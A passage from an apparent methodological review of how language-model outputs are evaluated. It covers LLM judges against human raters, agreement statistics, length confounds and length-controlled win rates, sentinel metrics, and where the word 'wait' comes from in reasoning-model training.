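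Two people's flattery ratings correlate at only .22, so by the limit derived above, even a perfect judge would correlate at about .47 with one person. Claude's .45 is close to that limit, which suggests that its score was held down mainly by people's disagreement about flattery. On agreement with the user, the limit is about .65, and Claude fell well short with .30. These are rough estimates because there were only 160 conversations, and the difference between Claude's .30 and the .42 between two people could be due to chance.

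Claude also gave higher ratings than people did. For the ordinary version of the chatbot, people's average flattery rating was 5.4 and Claude's was 6.3, on a scale where 5 means neither flattering nor critical. For agreement with the user, the averages were 5.8 and 7.5. Both people and Claude rated the chatbot as sycophantic on average, though people rated it only mildly so. A correlation can't show that Claude's ratings were higher, because adding a point to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged.

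Claude was more dependable for comparing two versions of the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had prompted one version to be more sycophantic. People rated it 0.69 points more flattering than the ordinary version, and Claude rated it 0.63 points more. For agreement with the user, the increase was 1.16 points in people's ratings and 0.68 in Claude's, so Claude understated the change but got its direction right. Their main measure of sycophancy, the share of arguments that support what the user was already inclined to do, doesn't use the 1-to-9 scales.

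### Judges against 25,139 sets of expert ratings

Model judges did much worse on research ideas. Bao and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the questions in those papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it. They first had to pass a test on the rubric. After the researchers removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

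Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web) received the same rubric and scale. None of their scores correlated above .35 with the scientists' scores on any dimension. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

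A judge that gives many hypotheses nearly the same score has little basis for ranking them. This clustering would matter little if the ranking were still right, because correlation doesn't depend on how tightly scores are packed. But when Bao and colleagues used the scores to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel, the judges did about as well as chance. So did a count of unfamiliar two- and three-word sequences, a surface proxy for novelty. Asking the judges to compare the two hypotheses directly raised their accuracy to between 53% and 61%, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

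The judges also rated hypotheses from language models as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support this preference.

It is hard to say how much of the failure is due to the judges, because the scientists rated hypotheses based on their own papers, and the 61% agreement between experts comes from conference reviews, a different task. The scientists' ratings were partly predictable, however. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences, and in biology it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two new hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

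### Judges that miscount

In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) had language models write analogies and grade one another's work. One criterion was whether a text had "impressive length", and five judges applied it to the same short template. The lengths they reported in their comments ranged from 79 words, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the template a 4, to about 120, by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave it a 6. Nordfors prints a version of the template with its blanks filled in, which has 88 words, so 120 is far too high.

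The test somewhat understated what the judges can do. The prompt asked them to rate the length, not count the words, and Nordfors had switched off their reasoning and access to tools. A judge that could run a short program would get the count right. But many evaluators also use judges with a single prompt and a quick answer, and a judge that gets a text's length wrong by a third can't be relied on to count its hedges. Evaluators should use a program to count how often a word occurs, and a judge for what a program can't do, such as deciding whether "let me double-check" introduces a real check.

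### When the metric and the judge share a bias

If a metric is checked only against a model judge, the two may agree because both favor something other than quality, such as length. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of a reply's quality and its length, which are independent and have equal variance. A metric that counts only words would then have a correlation of about .71 with the judge and zero with quality. Adding more replies would make the estimate of the .71 correlation more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

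Using several judges does not remove a bias they all share. Nordfors estimates how well each model spots factual errors from how closely its ratings follow the group's shared pattern, and acknowledges that a misunderstanding shared by the judges would look like truth. The method also gives a judge a lower score for disagreeing with the group, whether or not that judge is right. An artificial judge that reproduced the consensus exactly scored 5.15 for competence, and reversing a fifth of its verdicts lowered that to 3.79.

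Human ratings help, but Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may also agree because similar biases affect both. Making a judge copy people's habits can even raise agreement. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) compared scores for summaries with measures that included word count and readability formulas. It reports that telling GPT models to use the measures that human scores followed brought the models closer to people. If people were following length, the judge would take on that bias, as an essay-scoring program can.

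Judges can still be useful as a reference. Claude detected the more sycophantic chatbot, as people did, and GPT-4o agreed closely with people about mathematical reasoning. Peer grading can also pass an outside test. Nordfors found a correlation of .98 across twelve models between their total scores and their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-written science questions with known answers. However, that is system-level agreement among models of very different strength, and the figures for individual judges were unstable. One judge's score for spotting errors was 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three runs of the same game.

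A reasonable reply to the charge of circularity is therefore that a model judge can replace human raters once its ratings have matched theirs on the same task and the same kind of text. But the human-rated sample has to include replies whose quality doesn't track the counted feature, such as bad long answers and good short ones. If the better answers are nearly always longer, a judge that rewards only length will agree with people almost as well as one that assesses content.

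## Statistics of agreement and controls for length

Suppose that raters mark 200 of 1,000 replies as hedged, a program that searches for words such as "perhaps" flags 250, and 150 replies are in both groups. Those numbers fix the rest of the table:

| | Raters: hedged | Raters: not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter: flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Counter: not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

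The raters and the counter give the same label to 850 replies, so their *raw agreement* is 0.85. Even a program that never flagged anything would reach 0.80, because 800 of the replies aren't hedged.

*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If the counter had handed out its 250 flags at random, it and the raters would both mark a reply as hedged 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time, and both mark it as unhedged 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and

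$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

The counter covers 57% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

Kappa lumps two kinds of error together, so it helps to report them separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of hedged replies that the counter flags, here 150 of 200, or 0.75. *Specificity* is the share of unhedged replies that it leaves alone, here 700 of 800, or 0.875. Low sensitivity suggests that the cue list misses ways of hedging, and low specificity that the listed words often occur in replies that don't hedge. (The two figures also make it possible to correct the counter's rate of hedged replies, 25%, towards the raters' 20%.)

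Kappa also depends on how common hedging is. If the same counter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is run on 10,000 replies of which only 200 are hedged, it correctly flags 150 and wrongly flags 1,225. Raw agreement rises slightly, to 0.87, but kappa falls to 0.16, even though the counter distinguishes hedged from unhedged replies as well as before. Kappas from two collections with very different shares of hedged replies therefore aren't comparable.

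Kappa statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Randolph's kappa assumes that every label is equally likely, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond correlation*. With two labels, that makes chance agreement 0.50, and the table above gives a kappa of 0.70 instead of 0.57. Elangovan and colleagues also report a case where correcting for chance makes a judge look useless. In 26 comparisons of two chatbots where the human raters all agreed, Claude 3 Sonnet preferred the same chatbot every time and matched the humans in 92% of them, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was −0.02. The humans had preferred that chatbot in 92% of the comparisons, so a judge could match them that often by always choosing it, without reading the responses.

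### Scores and rankings

If both the metric and the ratings are numbers, the usual statistic is the *Pearson correlation*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the metric's score for text $i$, $y_i$ is its rating, and the bars mark averages. Pearson's $r$ measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and a single extreme point can dominate it. If four models have metric scores of 1, 1, 2 and 2 and quality ratings of 1, 2, 1 and 2, the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth model that scores 10 on both raises it to 0.98, although the metric's scores for the other four are still unrelated to their ratings.

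*Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each number with its rank before computing $r$, which lowers the five-model figure to 0.56. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the raters do. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), machine translation researchers introduced it for comparing whole systems because Pearson's correlation is sensitive to outliers.

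Ties cause trouble for phrase counts in particular, since many replies contain no listed phrase at all. *Kendall's tau* counts the pairs that metric and raters order the same way, $C$, and the pairs that they order differently, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

$T_h$ is the number of pairs that tie only in the human ratings, and $T_m$ is the number that tie only in the metric. A metric gets no credit for correctly giving two equally good texts the same score. The Conference on Machine Translation, which holds a yearly competition among metrics, therefore adopted a form of pairwise accuracy that counts correct ties. The organisers fitted each metric's threshold, below which a difference in scores counts as a tie, to the test data.

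Perrella, Proietti and colleagues showed in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) that this favours metrics with finely graded scores. They added tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4-based judge that gives only a few distinct values. On data without human ties, the noisy version would rank second and the original second to last, even though the noise contains no information about quality. A raw hedge count is as coarse as GEMBA-MQM's scores. Turning it into a rate per word breaks the ties between replies with one hedge each, but only by putting the shorter reply first, which has nothing to do with how the reply hedges.

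### Models, prompts and single replies

In a hypothetical test, three models answer the same three questions. A program measures how often a given phrase occurs per word in each answer, and raters grade the answer's quality from 1 to 9.

| Model | Word rates | Quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The models' averages are 2, 5 and 8 on both measures, so the system-level correlation is +1. Within each model the correlation is −1: the more often the phrase occurs, the worse the answer. Pooling all nine answers gives a rank correlation of 0.8. In each model the two ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2, so the squared differences $d^2$ add up to 24, and with $n = 9$ answers

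$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{9 \times 80} = 0.8$$

Comparing the three models' answers to one question at a time gives +1 again. All of these figures are correct. Selecting by word rate would yield the best model but the worst of model C's answers.

This pattern could easily arise with "wait". A stronger model might write it more often than a weaker one because it checks its work more, while each model writes it most often on the questions that are hardest for it.

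"Item-level correlation" can mean different things in different papers. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) define "summary-level" correlation as the correlation across systems on each source text, averaged over the texts. That corresponds to taking one question at a time, and in the example it would not show the −1 at all. They suggest using system-level correlation to choose a system, summary-level correlation to choose the best of several candidates, and yes-or-no classification to detect bad texts.

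In real data, too, a metric's correlation with human judgement can differ between single texts and whole systems. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, collected 223 short texts from each of nine programs that turn database entries into sentences, and had crowdworkers rate them for grammar, fluency and whether they conveyed the data. Text by text, every correlation between three automatic metrics and the human ratings was statistically significant, from .49 to .73. Across the nine programs, the only significant correlation was between METEOR, an overlap metric, and ratings of how well a text conveyed the data. Part of the difference is that nine data points are very few, so the missing correlations may be real but undetected. Shimorina notes that in machine translation, metrics usually correlate well with human judgement for whole systems and much less well for single sentences.

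### Systems of similar quality

The high system-level figures also depend on which systems are compared. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes results from the Conference on Machine Translation in which leading metrics correlated with human scores at up to .9 across a large group of systems. Among the four best systems alone, some correlations were negative.

Even a decent metric should show some of this drop. Suppose a metric equals a system's true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The metric correlates with quality at .89 among systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 2, but at .24 among systems whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.25, though its errors are no larger. So a metric can measure the right thing and still correlate poorly with quality among similar systems. But the high correlation can't be used to judge how well the metric compares systems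 close in quality, and most comparisons in research are between such systems.

Daniel Deutsch and colleagues found that summarisation papers typically reported an improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, the single-word overlap score, on a standard set of news articles. Dai and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 has almost no correlation with human judgement when systems are that close. ROUGE-1 does rank two systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points.

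A metric's correlation with human ratings can depend as much on the texts as on the systems being compared. In *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024) compared metrics with human ratings of relevance, meaning whether a summary contains the main ideas of its source. GRUEN, a score for linguistic quality, had a system-level correlation of .59 on news and −.37 on government reports, while ROUGE-1's correlation rose from .59 to .92. GRUEN isn't meant to measure relevance, and the better-written news summaries probably just happened to be more relevant.

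### The ceiling that raters set

Errors in the ratings lower a correlation too. If the errors are independent, the correlation one observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{metric}} \, R_{\text{ratings}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability, the correlation that one would get by repeating the measurement. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. A word count is perfectly repeatable, so $R_{\text{metric}}$ is 1 and only the ratings matter. If their reliability is 0.64, even a perfect metric can't correlate with them above $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to a true one of 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50. The $\sqrt{\rho}$ limit for a single rater is the same formula, because one rater's reliability is just the correlation between two raters.

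For the average of several raters, *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the ceiling as

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + v/n}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of true quality across texts, $v$ the average variance among people rating the same text, and $n$ the number of raters per text. With $V = 0.64$, $v = 1.08$ and three raters, it comes to 0.8. Twelve raters would raise it to about 0.94.

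*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) handles collections whose texts have different numbers of ratings, as most real ones do. It estimates the rating error for each text, averages these estimates and subtracts the result from the total variance of the texts' average ratings. Cumlin recommends at least 50 texts with three ratings each. The method mainly helps to show whether a low correlation is due to the metric or to unreliable ratings. For example, a program that scores the quality of speech recordings correlated at .87 with listeners' ratings, where the reliability of the ratings set a ceiling of .95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was .39 and the ceiling .70, so unreliable ratings explain some of the drop, but the program still fell well short of the ceiling.

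If all the raters like long replies, that shared preference makes them agree with one another, and the formula counts it as true quality rather than error. High reliability therefore can't show that the ratings measure the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) demonstrates this with SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the average rating has a reliability of .79 for the experts and .83 for the crowdworkers. A model judge correlated at .57 with the experts and .03 with the crowdworkers. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives .64 and .03, which does not narrow the gap.

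The judge was not the main reason for its low agreement with the crowdworkers. The experts' coherence ratings correlated with the crowdworkers' at only .04, and a judge 64 times the size of the smallest one tested agreed with the crowdworkers hardly any better. Narayanan found that the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but not detectably with the system that had summarised it, while the experts' ratings varied with the system. The experts had also revised their ratings after seeing one another's, so it isn't clear whether expertise or procedure made the difference. In either case, a phrase count that correlates with one panel's ratings may not correlate at all with another's.

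### What a single correlation leaves out

Elangovan and colleagues studied how agreement changes with the raters' certainty. One test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each pair. Claude 3 Sonnet also labelled them, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to compare its most common answer with the human majority.

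| Pairs | Share of data | Among people | Claude and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | .70 | .72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | .83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | .39 | .66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | .04 | .37 |

On the pairs where all five people gave the same answer, Claude gave a different one 11% of the time. It looks as good as another person in the top row because of the doubtful pairs, where people disagree so much that almost any labeller compares well with them. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with a labeller that answers at random. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random answer always matches one of them, so it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

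The comparison in the table is a little unfair to Claude in the second row, where people score 1.00 by definition because the researchers selected those pairs for unanimity. It is also generous to Claude, whose answers are compared with a majority vote, a less noisy target than the individual answers used in the human column. The 11% doesn't depend on either choice. For a hedge counter, the equivalent is its error rate on replies that the raters unanimously marked as hedged or as unhedged.

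A correlation also stays the same if the scores are too high or too low overall, as Claude's flattery ratings were, but Krippendorff's alpha falls. On the relevance of summaries, a GPT-4 judge had a rank correlation of .53 with people's median ratings but an alpha of only .25. On coherence, another judge, Mistral Large, never gave the lowest mark and hardly ever gave the highest, though people's median rating was the highest mark for over 24% of the summaries. A plot of the two sets of scores would make this obvious.

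### Taking length out of a correlation

A phrase count can correlate with quality only because both rise with length. *Partial correlation* estimates what remains once length is out of the way. One way to compute it is to predict the metric from length with a straight line, predict quality from length in the same way, and correlate the two sets of leftovers. With $m$ for the metric, $q$ for quality and $\ell$ for length, the result is

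$$r_{mq\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{mq} - r_{m\ell}\, r_{q\ell}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{m\ell}^2)(1 - r_{q\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose the metric correlates with quality at 0.50 and with length at 0.80, while quality correlates with length at 0.60. Then

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.80 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.64)(1 - 0.36)}} = \frac{0.02}{0.48} \approx 0.04$$

In this example, almost none of the phrase list's 0.50 correlation with human judgement remains after controlling for length. The phrase list is also a worse guide to quality than word count, which correlates at 0.60.

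The control doesn't always remove the effect. Narayanan's judge tended to score summaries by their length, and some systems wrote much longer summaries than others. Yet taking the logarithm of length out of the judge's scores lowered the share of their variance that depended on the system only from .395 to .369, so length explained little of what the judge saw in the systems. (The formula removes only a straight-line relationship. Using the logarithm is a common choice because ten extra words matter more in a short text than in a long one.)

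A model judge needs a slightly different check, because human raters may reward length too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating the appropriateness of language learners' requests, subtracts the human score from the judge's score and tests whether the difference grows with length. In its simulated data, length correlated at .38 with human scores and at .56 with the judge's. Each standard deviation of extra length, about ten words, increased the difference by 0.23 points. The simulation had a built-in length bias, which none of the tutorial's earlier checks on reliability and agreement had detected.

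### Metrics that followed length and perplexity

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) give the best-known warning about such confounding in text generation, in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They examined neural networks that other researchers had trained to score chatbot replies without a reference answer. They compared the scores with human ratings on three sets of conversations, and also with two simple measures that ignore what the other speaker said: the length of the reply and its *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text.

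The table shows the correlations for three of the scorers. The last column gives whichever of the two simple measures had the larger correlation with that scorer, ignoring the sign.

| Conversations | Scorer | With human ratings | With length or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | DialogRPT | −.03 | .09 (length) |
| | MAUDE | .30 | .37 (perplexity) |
| | USL-H | .50 | .51 (length) |
| TopicalChat | DialogRPT | .12 | .27 (length) |
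| | MAUDE | .14 | .24 (perplexity) |
| | USL-H | .32 | .36 (length) |
| DailyDialog | DialogRPT | .03 | .36 (length) |
| | MAUDE | −.07 | .10 (length) |
| | USL-H | .09 | −.21 (length) |

In all nine cases, the scorer's scores correlated more strongly with length or perplexity than with human ratings, though in some the difference is tiny. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted the human ratings better than any of the trained scorers did. These results don't quite prove that the scorers had learned nothing else, because a score that tracked quality perfectly would also correlate with length wherever people preferred longer replies.

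Durmus and colleagues studied two networks for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, and compared them with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word. One network, DAE, correlated at .38 with human ratings and at .76 with density. Copying is a fair sign of faithfulness when some systems copy and others rephrase. Across all pairs of 16 systems, density identified the more faithful one 81% of the time and DAE 80%. But among the systems that rephrase and are still mostly faithful, density was right in 40% of pairs and DAE in 38%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

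Durmus and colleagues then trained a new network to score faithfulness, along with a second component that predicted density from the network's internal representation. Training adjusted the representation to make those predictions inaccurate. The resulting scores correlated with density at only .28, and pairwise accuracy rose to 59% among the rephrasing systems and was 85% across all pairs. Removing the shortcut helped, but 59% is still too low to rely on much.

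Later work found similar patterns in other fields. In translation, Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble, a leading trained metric, almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, although professional annotators had rated many of these translations perfect or nearly perfect. Here length lowered the score. Annotators also found more errors in longer translations on average, so the network may have learned this tendency and applied it even to long translations with few or no errors. Since 2022, researchers have mostly worked on detecting such shortcuts and correcting for them.

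### Deliberately uninformed baselines

Perrella and colleagues built *sentinel metrics*, which could not judge translation quality, to see how high the competition would rank them. One was a network trained on human ratings that received the sentence to be translated but not the translation. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

In the 2023 competition's Chinese-to-English data, the sentinel would have placed fourth by the official item-level correlation, ahead of several respected metrics and of GEMBA-MQM, which placed seventh. Metrics too close to separate share a place. Some sentences are hard to translate, most systems do badly on them, and a network can learn to recognise them. Because the competition pooled translations of different sentences, a metric could achieve a high correlation by predicting difficulty. When Perrella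 and colleagues compared only translations of the same sentence, the sentinel fell to the bottom and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first.

The organisers included sentinels in the following year's competition. Sentinels help test the statistics as well as the metrics. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), for example, the source-only sentinel ranks 25th under three ways of computing item-level agreement and 13th under another.

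When checking a phrase count against human ratings, an evaluator can, with little extra work, run the same check on reply length and on a score that depends only on the user's question. If the count correlates with the ratings at .40 but length alone reaches .45, the count's correlation is little evidence that it is a useful measure of quality. The question-only score tests for a different problem. If hard questions produce both more uses of "wait" and lower ratings, both the question-only score and the count will correlate with the ratings, even if "wait" has no bearing on which of two answers to the same question is better.

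### Comparison at equal length

*Length-controlled comparison* gives each model a score, which leaderboards need and a correlation alone doesn't provide. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard version. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

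The raw win rate was easy to inflate. Telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary replies from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma} + b_x\right)$$

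The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is the one that turns a reward model's scores into a probability. Here $a$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, and $b_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two replies, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero after fitting and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of how the model would have done with replies as long as the baseline's.

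A model that is exactly as good as the baseline has $a$ and $b_x$ equal to zero. If its replies are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi$ is 1, the judge prefers it 68% of the time. Removing the length term lowers this to 50%.

The correction worked well. With it, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, rose from .94 to .98 across 38 models. This increase is less certain than the fall in sensitivity to length, because it could be due to chance (the test against the original gave $p = 0.07$) and people's votes in the Arena may themselves favour certain lengths.

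Controlling for length by regression doesn't remove the effect of length completely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. The regression can also be gamed. Someone could cut most replies to a few characters and leave intact only the strong ones that match the baseline's length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win at equal length. Replies altered this way had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a plain version of the regression gave them 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of $\phi$, which lowered this to 12.2%.

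A simpler control is to compute a model's win rate separately for instructions where its reply is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, then average the two. This needs enough replies of both kinds, and it was far easier to cheat. To measure a judge's length bias directly, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second has a length bias of 30 percentage points.

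Later researchers use length control to check whether a training method improves replies or only lengthens them. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a model's score on hard prompts fell from 20.40 to 17.30 with length control. It still scored higher than the rival methods, but the closest was at 16.93 with the same control.

### Edited pairs

Regression can adjust only for measured variables, and longer replies may differ from shorter ones in unmeasured ways. Editing a reply avoids this problem, as when Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote replies and Walsh and Ivan padded answers.

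Two kinds of edit can test a phrase count. In the shop example, adding "Wait, let me double-check" to the correct answer raises the count from zero without changing the arithmetic, although a good measure of reasoning should hardly change. Changing the final "$75" to "$80" makes the answer wrong but leaves the count at zero, although a good measure should fall. A phrase count fails both tests by construction. It is also worth giving raters the first test, to see whether they score the padded version higher.

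Dai and colleagues describe work by Ori Ernst and colleagues on metrics that compare a summary with a reference. On SummEval, these metrics correlated well with human ratings of fluency and factual consistency, but they failed to detect summaries in which every verb had lost its ending or the correct names had been swapped for others from the article. This happened partly because ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, as they did for Page's essays. To correct for this, Ernst and colleagues sorted summaries into groups with nearly the same rating on one quality and computed correlations for the other qualities within each group. Sorting replies into bands of similar length controls for length in the same way.

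Changing only the length of a text is harder than it looks. *Penalizing Length* (2025), an audit of metrics for translation quality, separates adding correct content from using more words for the same content. A metric might reasonably respond to one and not the other.

### When length is part of quality

All of these controls treat length as a nuisance, which it sometimes isn't. Someone who asks a professor for an extension will usually do better to give a reason and offer a new date. These additions make the request longer, but they also make it appropriate, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out about requests in general. Controlling the ratings for length therefore also removes some of the differences in appropriateness.

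Two different situations can produce correlations of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.60, and therefore the same partial correlation of 0.04. In one, raters like long answers for no good reason, and the phrase count rises with length. Controlling for length then shows that the metric doesn't measure quality. In the other, careful reasoning adds real steps that improve and lengthen the answer, and the counted phrases occur in those steps. Controlling for length then removes the effect of the reasoning that the metric was picking up.

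The same doubt applies to many reports of length bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. The association held among answers to the same question assessed by the same judge, after controlling for which model wrote them. It may reflect bias, but a longer answer may also mention a side effect that the shorter one left out.

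*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to test whether people prefer better outputs for their quality or their length. It compared outputs generated at different levels of quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. People preferred the better output 66.9% of the time. The size of the difference in length had no detectable effect on their choices, which is slight evidence against a pure preference for length. The researchers then generated new outputs to reverse which was longer and asked the same people to choose again. They still conclude that they can't separate length bias from substance, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and giving a model a word target may change more than the length of its output.

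Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if their replies had equal length. That suits someone who wants to stop developers from winning by padding, but is less suitable for someone choosing a chatbot, who will get the replies at their actual length. It makes sense to report results with and without the length control, and to use edited pairs to test whether padding alone raises the ratings.

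The objection also supports phrase counts less than it may seem to. Even if every extra word in the worked example improved the answer, length alone would still predict quality better than the phrase list (0.60 against 0.50), and adding the list to length would barely improve the prediction.

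## Reasoning words, reasoning length and the quality of reasoning

Many people who work with reasoning models believe that a model reasons better when it writes "wait" more often and thinks at greater length. Much of this belief comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. During its reinforcement learning, words such as "wait" became several times as frequent while its answers improved, and DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which the model appeared to stop and re-evaluate an earlier step. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues then reported in *s1* (2025) that appending "wait" to a model's reasoning to make it continue could raise its accuracy.

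The evidence soon became mixed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which repeatedly adding "wait" helped at first but eventually lowered accuracy, and other work in which shorter traces did better. The belief also combines two claims that need separate tests: that the word marks a real second look, and that a real second look fixes mistakes.

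### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word through the training histories of open models. They measured its rate in 120 released or final models, mostly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The main groups were:

| Training history | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
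| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

The 18 runs in the top row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of them, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. In the other, which started from Qwen3-4B, it rose from almost no uses to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned to do this from reasoning data, but they couldn't confirm it.

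Three models that developers trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, show how little the word has to do with accuracy:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |

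Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. A ranking by word rate would put it far behind the other two, although it did slightly better than both.

The developers of the OLMo-3 family released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training. In these models, the word became common before any reinforcement learning. Its rate rose from 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining, the long first stage on general text, to 4.03 after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. The released reinforcement-learning recipe then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues ran their own recipe from the same base for 400 steps, the rate fell by 19%.

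They also tested whether reinforcement learning would amplify a word they had planted. They took a small mathematics model that almost never writes "wait" and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it never used the word in about 3.1 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

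Training did not penalise the word "wait", but it might have removed it just by favouring short replies, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies had hit the length limit and earned no reward. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. Among finished replies, the rate of "wait" still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. In a parallel run with "Next," planted in place of "Wait,", accuracy reached 66.6%.

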